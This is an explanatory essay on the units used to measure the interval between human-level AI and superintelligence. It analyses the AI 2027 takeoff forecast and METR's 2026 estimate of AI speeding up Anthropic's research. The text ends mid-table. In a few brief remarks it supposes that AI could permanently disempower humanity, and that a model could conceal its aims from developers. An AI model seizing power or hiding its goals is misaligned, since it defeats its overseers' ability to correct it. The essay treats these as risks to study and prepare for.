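# Calendar time, model generations, effective compute or research effort: how to measure the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence

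## What is the interval, and in what units can it be measured?

Forecasters have debated the length of the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence for more than a decade, usually under the name "takeoff". The interval starts with human-level AI, which can do most of the research work of skilled people, and ends with superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Forecasts mostly give its length in months or years. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2023) guessed less than a year, counting from AI that performs practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional.

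Neither "human-level AI" nor "superintelligence", the two ends of the interval, has a precise definition. The researcher Ajeya Cotra, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls both terms "very slippery". She notes that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two tend to have a weaker version in mind, so they date the start of the interval earlier and report a longer one. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same systems on the same dates and still disagree about how many months the interval lasts.

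The interval matters for safety because of what researchers can study while it lasts. Safety learning is growth in the knowledge developers need to make, test and oversee more capable AI safely, such as how to detect whether a model conceals its aims. Before the interval, researchers work on weaker systems and have to guess which findings will carry over. During it, they can study the systems they need to make safe, or close relatives of them, for the first time, and some of those systems can help with the research. Afterwards, developers face machines that outthink them, and they may be unable to correct a mistake. The danger begins before the interval ends, however. Davidson thinks that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely already disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

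### Four measures

Calendar time is ordinary months and years. Some work on AI risk may take years no matter how many people work on it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that certain remedies, such as improving slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people begin before AI research speeds up sharply.

A model generation is one step from a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) to a more capable successor. This unit is imprecise because developers also give new version numbers to small improvements, and people disagree about how large a step should count. As one reference point, the review of Davidson's report on the blog Astral Codex Ten puts the effective compute of OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 100 times that of GPT-3.

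Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a reference year. A driver whose new car burns half as much fuel per kilometre gets as far on 20 litres as the old car went on 40, and could speak of having 40 "effective litres" in the tank. The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and Davidson illustrates the idea by supposing that one FLOP spent with the software of 2025 might be worth ten spent with the software of 2020. For the largest training run he writes:

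effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on FLOP

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. Spending ten times as much raises effective compute by the same amount as making algorithms ten times as efficient.

Research effort is the labour that people or AI systems put into research, measured in human researcher-years. Three painters who work on a house for four days put in twelve painter-days. Twelve painters would put in the same amount in one day, but they couldn't finish the house that day because the undercoat has to dry before the next coat goes on.

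### Labour and progress

"Research effort" can mean either the work put in, measured in researcher-years, or the progress that results. Progress is usually measured in human-only years. One human-only year is the progress a human team would make in a year without AI help. A project's progress multiplier is the number of human-only years of progress it makes per calendar year.

A calculation of Davidson's, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, gives a sense of the sizes. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers work on AI software and that its efficiency doubles every two years. One doubling then costs 40,000 researcher-years. Later doublings are harder, because researchers find the easy improvements first, and Davidson assumes that by the time human-level AI arrives the cost has risen a hundredfold, to 4 million researcher-years. He also assumes that the computers used to train such an AI could afterwards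 run 100 million copies of it on software research, each as productive as a person. These copies would deliver the next doubling in about a month on his estimate. (Straight division gives nearer two weeks.)

That one doubling is worth two years of progress at the early pace of the original 20,000 researchers. The same 20,000 people would need 200 years for it starting from the later point, where each doubling takes a hundred times as much work. Both numbers are defensible measures of "years of progress". The convention here is the second, so a human-only year is the progress the human team would make in a year from the same starting point, on problems as hard as they have become by then.

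The calculation also takes for granted that labour converts into progress without loss. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson himself says that doubling the research talent less than doubles the rate of progress, because people duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. A simple way to write this down is

progress multiplier = (AI labour ÷ human labour)^λ

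where λ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means a heavier loss. The 100 million copies amount to 5,000 times the labour of the 20,000 people. With λ = 1 the multiplier is 5,000. With λ = 0.5, a value picked only for illustration, it is about 70. The labour is the same in both cases, so a forecast that promises "thousands of years of research" tells the reader little until it says whether it counts labour or progress.

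### From durations to years of progress

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which set the terms of the debate, measured the step from human-level AI to superintelligence in calendar time. According to the research group AI Impacts, he defined a slow takeoff as one that lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He sorted takeoffs by duration because it limits which responses people have time for. He also had a rudimentary version of the split between labour and progress. In his formula, as given in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter on the subject, the rate of change in intelligence equals "optimization power" (the effort applied) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of making the system smarter by applying effort).

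In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that does not require agreement on what counts as human-level. In the wording that AI Impacts quotes, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Statisticians could check this, at least after the fact. But the definition drops both of Bostrom's endpoints and concerns the extent to which weaker AI will have changed the economy before the most dramatic growth begins.

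*Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that output is the wrong thing to watch. More capable AI would lead to both faster growth and loss of control, but each would have its own delay, so they would not necessarily arrive together. Kokotajlo argued that the event that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk, and that it could come years before growth speeds up. As a historical parallel, he noted that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, while world growth sped up only around 1850. He warned against relying on this analogy and reported that Christiano remained unconvinced, partly because AI products may go from development to wide use much faster than earlier technologies did.

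Kokotajlo's post also proposed an alternative, which has had less attention than his objection. He wanted to define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer, such as whether alarming but survivable accidents come first and whether people are aware of the risk. Such a definition is hard to make precise, but he preferred a vague definition of the right thing to an exact definition of a proxy. The same preference motivates the question of how much safety learning an interval allows.

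In 2023 Davidson returned to calendar time, but he calculated it from effective compute. His main figure covers an earlier stretch than Bostrom's, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (a threshold he admits is fairly arbitrary) to AI that could automate all of them. He first estimates the distance between the two in effective compute, with a best guess of a factor of 10,000, and then divides it by the average speed at which developers cover it. In his best-guess scenario, the interval is about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research and development and about 5 years if it does. Both runs of the model use the same distance, so the seven-year difference comes entirely from speed. He uses the same reasoning to guess that superintelligence would follow human-level AI in less than a year, because AI workers would multiply the effort on software more than tenfold. This guess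 assumes that humanity doesn't choose to go slower, which the companion post says it could and should do.

In a later proposal on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra supposes that AI takes over all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, the answer soon reaches centuries, and a six-month lead in AI could become a lead of centuries in weapons. She measures progress in physical technology because she wants to describe what people outside the AI companies would notice. For safety learning, the relevant progress is in AI research, but the same kind of measure applies. A calendar year no longer stands for a fixed amount of progress, so a forecaster has to state how many years of progress at the old pace it represents.

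### One interval in several units

A hypothetical case shows how much the measurements can differ. A company with 1,000 human researchers builds a human-level AI in January and a superintelligence by the end of June. In between, it runs 200,000 AI researchers, each as productive as a person, and trains a new model every two months.

| Measure | Amount | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
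| Calendar time | 6 months | January to June |
| Model generations | 3 | one successor every two months |
| Effective compute | 1,000-fold growth | tenfold per generation |
| Research effort, as labour | 100,000 researcher-years | 200,000 AI researchers for half a year |
| Progress | 20 human-only years | a progress multiplier of 40 for half a year |

The human staff alone would need a century to put in that much labour and, under the assumed multiplier, 20 years to make that much progress. Yet a government inspectorate that takes nine months to examine a model would not finish examining the first one. A safety team can test only three times whether its method still works on a more capable successor, and has to act on each result within two months. If the company devotes nearly all of its AI labour to making models more capable, the 20 years' worth of progress is in capability research, and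 safety research may have advanced much less.

People will probably underestimate what researchers could learn in this case if they hear that the interval is "six months", and overestimate it if they hear "100,000 researcher-years". One way to judge a measure is to double it, hold the others fixed, and ask whether researchers would learn more about safety.

Doubling the calendar time here means spreading the same 100,000 researcher-years over a full year, with half as many AI researchers working at a time, and the inspectorate can now finish its first examination. Doubling the generations gives six models instead of three, each with about 3.2 times the effective compute of its predecessor rather than ten times, so researchers see more intermediate systems before reaching the same final one. The natural way to double effective compute is to take six tenfold steps instead of three. The final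 system is then much further from the first, and it is not obvious that anyone has learned more about safety. Doubling the research effort means that 400,000 AI researchers work for the same six months and have the same three new models to study.

In practice, the measures are not independent. For example, research on algorithms raises effective compute, so adding researchers would ordinarily raise it. Effective compute stays fixed only if the company assigns them to other work, such as safety, or chooses not to train the larger models that their discoveries allow.

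## How can one calendar year contain a century of research?

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain whose AI systems gradually take over its research. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, give the estimates behind the scenario's fastest period of progress. They suppose that AI can do all the coding in AI research by March 2027, and their median estimate of the time from then to superintelligence is about one year. By their figures, human researchers without AI help would need more than a century to make the same progress. Both figures assume that training compute stays fixed, so all the improvement comes from better algorithms and data.

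### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland mark the route with four milestones:

- A superhuman coder does the coding tasks of AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. On 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many of these coders as it has human researchers.
- A superhuman AI researcher does the whole job of the best human researcher, including the choice of experiments, with the same advantage in speed and numbers.
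- A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the company's best researcher by twice the margin by which that person exceeds the median one, on a logarithmic scale.
- Superintelligence has that kind of lead over the best human professional in every cognitive task.

They estimate how many years humans alone would need to get from each milestone to the next, and the progress multiplier that AI at each milestone would give.

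| From | To | Human-only years: median (80% interval) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | rises from 5 to 25 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | rises from 25 to 250 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | rises from 250 to 2,000 |

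The medians add up to 118 human-only years. A superhuman coder still depends on people to decide which experiments are worth running, so it comes somewhat before human-level AI, while a superhuman AI researcher comes after human-level AI. At least 114 of the 118 years therefore fall between human-level AI and superintelligence.

### Where the gaps come from

The estimate of four years between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher is a judgement based on several possible cases. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder can already do everything else a researcher does, and a 25% chance that it only needs new training environments, which would take people about two years to build. In the remaining cases, either the missing skills need much more computation to train, or developers have to solve a scientific problem such as learning from less data. They guess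 that either would take about five years.

They calculate the next gap from a rule of diminishing returns, under which AI gets better by a fixed factor each time the total amount of research doubles. They suppose that the field has done about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. Another five years of research at that pace bring AI to the level of the best researcher, which multiplies the total by 1.5. A superintelligent AI researcher is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so the total has to be multiplied by 1.5 twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes about 19 more years of research at the 2025 pace.

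They assume the final gap requires a further climb about one and a half times as large. Arithmetic with the median inputs gives 80 years. Their simulation, which draws each input from a range, gives a median of 95 years.

The century therefore depends almost entirely on the guess that it takes five years to get from the median researcher to the best. If it takes ten, the same rule gives 60 years for the next gap and 560 for the last. Nobody has measured this number, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for it runs from 1 to 25 years.

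Under this rule, going from 15 years of accumulated research to about 130 takes roughly three doublings, each needing twice as much research as the one before. Measured at an older and easier pace, the same progress would amount to far fewer years. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention that Davidson, in work then still unpublished, gave even odds that full automation of AI research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. His three years and their 118 are in different units, so the two forecasts are closer than they look. They still disagree, because Davidson expects returns to research to diminish much faster.

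### From human-only years to calendar time

If the multiplier stayed constant, dividing the human-only years by it would give the calendar time. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of a gap of three human-only years and a multiplier of 5, which takes 0.6 calendar years. Dividing each gap in the table by the multiplier at its start gives a total of 1.9 calendar years.

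That is too long, because AI improves while the company crosses the gap. Suppose that the multiplier rises from m₀ to m₁ across a gap of H human-only years, by the same percentage with every human-only year completed. After p of those years it has reached

m(p) = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/H)

A small piece of progress dp takes dp/m(p) of calendar time. Adding up the pieces from the start of the gap to its end gives the calendar time T:

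T = H × (1/m₀ − 1/m₁) ÷ ln(m₁/m₀)

For the gap between superhuman coder and superhuman AI researcher, this is 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or about 0.40 years.

| Gap | Human-only years | Calendar years by the formula | Median of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
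| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Whole distance | 118 | about 10 months | about 1 year |

The formula uses only the median of each quantity, so it leaves out the uncertainty. Its result also depends on how the multiplier grows. If the multiplier rose by a steady percentage per calendar month instead, the total would be about seven and a half months. In the top row, the simulation's result is lower mainly because the 15% chance that the gap is zero pulls the median down from 4 human-only years to about 3.4.

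The simulation gives a longer total than the formula because the median of a total is not generally the sum of its parts' medians. If a journey has three legs, and each takes 1 month with a probability of 60% and 20 months otherwise, the median for each leg is 1 month and the three medians add up to 3 months. But the chance that all three legs are short is only 22%, and the median for the whole journey is 22 months. The gaps in the forecast also have long tails. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

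Progress is also very unevenly spread over the ten months. About 80% of the human-only years fall into the last two. A month at the start contains five months of human-only progress, and a month at the very end contains about 167 years of it. A developer who wants to know how much research an extra month would allow has to say which month it is. (Whether safety research would speed up as much as capability research is a separate matter.)

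Which of two forecasts is longer can depend on the unit. Kokotajlo and Lifland also consulted three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. For the gap between superhuman and superintelligent AI researcher, their combined estimate was 11.5 human-only years, compared with 19 in the main forecast, but they expected it to take one calendar year, compared with 0.3. They thought that less research was necessary but that AI would speed it up far less, by a factor of about 12 on average, while the main forecast implies more than 60.

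### A million researcher-years in a month

The labour that AI systems put in during the scenario is far greater than the progress they make. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes worked it out for October 2027, when OpenBrain has 330,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher thinking at 57 times human speed:

330,000 × 57 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.6 million researcher-years in one month

A hundred top researchers would need 16,000 years to put in as much. Byrnes wondered what all this labour could be for.

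The progress in that month is much smaller. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches the superhuman AI researcher in August and the superintelligent one in November. The multiplier in October is therefore between 25 and 250, which gives 2 to 21 human-only years of progress. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply a human team of about 1,700 people. If labour turned into progress without loss, 1.6 million researcher-years would produce as much progress as that team makes in about 940 years. OpenBrain gets between 0.2% and 2% of that.

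Part of the loss is only a matter of counting, since Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes about four copies to do the work of one fast researcher. Most of it is real, and their estimate for the superhuman AI researcher shows where it arises:

1. Working 30 times as fast leaves each researcher with a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work. Using informal polls of researchers, they reckon that this cuts the rate of progress to 22%, so a factor of 30 shrinks to about 7. (Their own formula gives 26%, which would make it nearly 8.)
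2. Having 30 times as many researchers adds only a factor of 3. The extra researchers can watch experiments more closely and think harder about their design, but they compete for the same computers.
3. Raising everyone to the level of the best researcher adds a factor of about 2.5.
4. Copies of one AI share the same blind spots, which costs about half of the total.

The result is a multiplier of about 26, rounded to 25, from 900 times as many researcher-years. This corresponds to a λ of about 0.47 in the formula that raises the ratio of AI labour to human labour to the power λ. That value is generous, because the multiplier includes the benefit of better researchers as well as more of them.

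Diminishing returns over time lengthen the gaps, which grow from 4 years to 95. They do not explain this loss, because human-only years already account for them.

One of the scenario's authors answered Byrnes in similar terms. If having 3,300 times as many researchers is worth only as much as making a team of 100 work 50 times as fast, the labour in October amounts to about 240 years of work by that team instead of 16,000. But the team would still have only one month's worth of computing power for its experiments.

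### Can the multiplier get that high?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the steps that stay slow limit the speedup of a whole process. Critics of the forecast apply it to research. They argue that if AI cannot speed up a task that takes up 10% of researchers' time, it cannot speed up research as a whole by more than a factor of 10.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI can also make each step more useful. Suppose running experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster. Even if everything else took no time, the team could run only twice as many experiments. But if an AI also chose experiments that each taught the team five times as much, progress would be ten times as fast. A superhuman AI researcher also leaves no tasks for slower humans, because by definition it does the whole job, though it still has to wait for computers to run the experiments.

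The reply is sound, but it depends heavily on better choice of experiments. If a slow step takes up 10% of the time, a multiplier of 2,000 requires experiments at least 200 times as informative as those people would choose. Kokotajlo and Lifland think even a factor of 1,000 is possible. They asked eight acquaintances, all current or former staff of leading AI companies, how much faster research would go if everyone were as good as the best researcher instead of the median one. The median answer was about six times, with better choice of experiments accounting for roughly a factor of three. They see no sign that the benefits of skill level off near the top of the human range, and they extrapolate from there, but such a small survey is weak evidence for a claim about minds far above that range.

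The essay *When Decades Become Days*, on the blog Second Thoughts, describes what it would take to reach the scenario's multiplier of 2,500 at superintelligence. One way would be to choose experiments ten times as well, learn five times as much from each, avoid the bugs that waste half of them, and run them on a twenty-fifth of the computing power. Each of these would be a remarkable achievement, and they would have to happen almost entirely inside the laboratory, because the schedule leaves little time to learn from use in the world. The essay illustrates what such use can reveal with the example of Waymo, a self-driving car company that rented a car park in San Francisco, where its idle cars began honking at one another at night. The developers had apparently not foreseen this and found out only because the cars were in use.

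The essay also cites Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo has answered that this is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. The fallacy probably affects the estimate of human-only years more than the multiplier, since unforeseen problems would delay a human team too.

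The ten months would become twenty if every multiplier were half as large as Kokotajlo and Lifland think, or if every gap were twice as long. Those twenty months would contain 118 human-only years in the first case and 236 in the second. Someone who knows only the twenty-month figure cannot tell which case applies, though in the second, researchers would have twice as much progress to make and possibly twice as much to understand.

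Kokotajlo and Lifland do not claim much precision. An itemised estimate of the speed-ups for the superhuman AI researcher gave a factor of 417, which they set aside partly because it felt too high. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", since there is too little evidence for anything firmer.

### An interval that is short in every unit

Byrnes himself thinks the scenario has far too much research in it. He doubts that large language models can ever become superintelligent, and he expects a different kind of AI to replace them at some point. He thinks it may take only dozens or hundreds of researcher-years to get from when that new kind is first useful for anything important to when it is superintelligent.

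A human team of 1,700 would put in a hundred researcher-years in about three weeks. There might be no time for a series of intermediate models, and the team would hardly need AI help. The interval would then be short whether measured in calendar time, model generations or research effort. The remaining time would go to training the system, which Byrnes grants is not instantaneous. He says he is still puzzling over how fast the last step would be.

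He points to the game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero to show that a line of research can be important long before it is useful. They learned to play board games superbly but were almost useless for anything else. If superintelligence turned out to work more like them than like language models, a useful version of that kind of AI would not yet exist.

The author who replied to him found this possible but extreme, at about the 95th percentile of his expectations for speed. Frontier AI research already uses hundreds or perhaps a few thousand researcher-years annually, and he thinks closing the gap would take more than one year at that rate. Given diminishing returns and shared computers, he expects it to take at least thousands of researcher-years. He added that if language models discovered the new kind of AI, they would probably also be good enough to help with safety research. Byrnes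 expects them to be just another research tool, like the software libraries researchers already use.

Byrnes gave no argument for his view, so it is hard to assess. It does show that the calculation of 118 years assumes the AI at the start of the interval and the AI at the end belong to one continuous line of development. If they do not, years spent studying language models might teach researchers little about the system that eventually matters.

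### Later models and longer intervals

AI Futures Project has since replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December. The new model no longer starts from guesses about human-only years. It simulates the research itself, including the growing supply of computing power for experiments and "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The starting milestone is now an "automated coder", which can replace all of a company's human coders but does not need the thirtyfold advantage in speed and numbers that defines a superhuman coder.

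In the interview with AXRP, Lifland explains when progress would feed on itself fast enough to accelerate without more computing power. Two parameters decide it:

- β says how hard software is to improve. Making it ten times as efficient requires the total research done so far to grow by a factor of 10^β.
- M says how much the better software helps. When software becomes ten times as efficient, AI's research taste improves enough to raise the rate of research by a factor of 10^M.

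Each doubling of the progress multiplier takes 2^(β/M − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if M is larger than β. That ratio was about 0.7 in the 2025 forecast, but it is about 1.2 in the new model's median case, so doublings get slower.

Raising the multiplier from 25 to 2,000 takes a little more than six doublings. If the first takes two months, six take about 6 months with a ratio of 0.7, meaning each doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, and about 20 months with a ratio of 1.2. Growth in computing power, which this comparison leaves out, would shorten both times. The change comes mainly from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, which the group now bases on how fast AI has moved through the human range in other skills.

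The model still allows for a fast takeoff. In 38% of its simulations the doublings speed up from research taste alone, and in 17% they speed up at least as steeply as in the 2025 forecast. The model gives a 38% chance that the whole interval from superhuman coder to superintelligence is no longer than the old median. It also gives less weight to very long intervals than the old forecast did, because computing power keeps growing even if software progress stalls.

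With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that the time from automated coder to superintelligence is less than one year and a 43% chance that it is less than three. He adjusts these by judgement to 30% and 60%, because he expects AI to speed up the design and production of chips, which the model leaves out, and thinks companies will shift towards research that needs less computing power. In the interview, which AXRP published in August 2026 but recorded earlier in the year, he puts the median at two years and the 80th percentile at about ten.

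He also warns against estimating an interval by subtracting one median date from another. His median dates were 2032 for the automated coder and 2035 for AI that matches top experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years.

The group also corrected an error in how *AI 2027* modeled the years before the superhuman coder. It had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research at one moment, software would keep improving twice as fast indefinitely, which ignored diminishing returns. Lifland points out that the conversion from human-only years to calendar time does not have this flaw, because it compares people and AI at the same stage.

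In August 2026, the AI Futures Project changed the model again. A better algorithm makes an AI more capable only after developers have trained a model with it. The simulation now includes that training, whereas the 2025 forecast let improvements take effect at once. The change makes takeoff somewhat slower and very short intervals less likely, and the interval's length in calendar time now depends partly on how long a model generation takes.

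Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland as a forecaster for the update, also set a six-month minimum on the time from automated coder to expert-level AI in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for serial steps that the model may have missed. Other changes shorten the forecast takeoff. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves after seeing early results from an evaluation by P-Zero Research. Both he and Kokotajlo still expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts.

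The update also clarifies that its forecasts assume developers go as fast as is technically feasible, which earlier versions had left unclear. If a government or company paused between two milestones, the calendar time between them would increase, but the number of human-only years needed to reach the next milestone would stay the same.

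## How much has AI sped up AI research so far?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic improved its Claude models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had before. The study is the most direct measurement so far of how much research progress a leading AI company makes in a calendar year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, worked on it from 12 August to 29 October.

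### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and how much code its staff produced. METR also read internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tracked progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

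Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Overall, METR judges that progress on "well-specified tasks" is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Most of the project's staff share this view, but the team had real disagreements.

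The estimate also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can use. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's documentation for an earlier release, Claude Haiku 5.5, put the acceleration at 1.7, and the newer models raise it to 1.9. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

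METR lists reasons why the estimate may be wrong in either direction. The AECI consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If its normal pace was 25% higher than in the baseline period, the past year was only about 1.5 times as fast as normal. On the other hand, some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated growth in the models' real-world effects.

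Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defending the decision on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. That may be so, but METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides are unsure how to put it together.

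### What caused the doubling?

A developer can double its pace of progress without help from AI. The post *METR Time Horizons* points out that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index also became roughly twice as fast in early 2024, when AI could do very little research. METR's baseline starts in March of that year, so if Anthropic's models followed the same course as the rest of the field, the new doubling is in addition to the earlier one.

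Spending on computing power has grown rapidly, but steady growth in training compute produces steady progress, which the baseline period already includes. Compute could explain the faster progress only if it had started growing faster, and METR is confident that it did not.

Other causes remain possible, such as better researchers, more computing power for experiments or a few lucky discoveries. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and that other causes mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic removed METR's reasons, along with other material. If both estimates are right, the pace rose by 90% and AI accounts for about 70 of those 90 percentage points, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

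The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more capable models. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of the automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

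Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, the company still found no sustained doubling attributable to AI, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5. In early November, it wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold.

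Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

These positions are closer than they sound. A factor of 1.7 is too low if AI alone has to double the pace, but 1.9 is about enough if the pace only has to double overall, with AI as the main cause. The baseline also matters, because the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, while METR used the average over a period that may have been slow. With a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the company has reached the threshold.

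### How much extra labour would it take?

To double the pace of capability progress, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra infers the amount of research labour from the measured pace of progress.

Her first step separates the two sources of growth in effective compute, algorithms and computing power. Training compute has not been growing any faster than before, so better algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to account for a share s of all progress, their own pace has to rise by a factor of

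(1 + s) ÷ s

for total progress to double. With s = 1/2, the factor is 3. With s = 2/3, it is 2.5. Cotra gives the same range, "~2.5-3x", and widens it to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

The next step is to convert the speedup in algorithmic progress into an increase in labour. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labour and experiments are about equally important. Under the usual economic formula for two such inputs, progress grows with the square root of labour, which is equivalent to setting λ = 0.5 in the formula for the progress multiplier. A company would therefore need four to nine times as much labour to find improvements two to three times as fast with the same computers.

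Cotra then allows for diminishing returns, which set in sooner when progress is faster. In the past, hiring and growth in compute offset them. Hiring has not sped up with the research, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She thinks the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold after several months.

The answer depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. If labour mattered less, with λ = 0.3, finding improvements two to three times as fast would take 10 to 39 times as much labour, even before allowing for diminishing returns. Cotra calls her figure very uncertain.

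It also refers to serial labour. A tenfold increase means that each researcher does ten days of work in one day, not that each has ten colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the same quantity by comparing AI with faster staff. AI gives a "4x serial labor acceleration" if the company would be equally happy to have no AI but staff who did four hours of work in every hour, meetings included.

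### What staff report and how much code they write

In informal polls on Anthropic's messaging system, employees who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, they had given about half that figure for Claude Mythos 5.

Cotra finds the match with her own estimate surprisingly good. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gives the polls little weight, because staff put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the company. METR had already criticised such evidence in May 2026, when its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions. The review also said METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

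People outside Anthropic report much smaller gains. In a METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent thought AI tools had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2 in early 2026, and METR doubts the gains are even that large. However, the respondents had ordinary access to AI, while Anthropic's staff have stronger models and far more computing power to run them.

A controlled trial would avoid the problem of self-reports, but trials are getting harder to run. METR had been timing software developers on tasks with and without AI. In February 2026, it reported that developers were increasingly withholding from the trial the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Lower pay may also have had an effect, since participants received $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first study. METR concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound on the speed-up. The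 bias gets worse as AI improves, because developers become less willing to work without it.

Counts of code do not depend on anyone's opinion. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but in a note published by METR, Kwa (2026) concludes from this increase that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. As a rough illustration, if coding and everything else contribute equally and the square-root rule holds again, eight times as much code would produce √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

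The weak point is Kwa's assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. An AI that writes unnecessarily long code would raise the line count without producing more research. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him and that his mathematics has been checked by Claude but not by a second person.

Evidence from the wider software industry suggests that much of the extra coding done with AI does not lead to finished products. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly.

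The estimates for Anthropic therefore cover a wide range, depending on what they measure:

| What has grown | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
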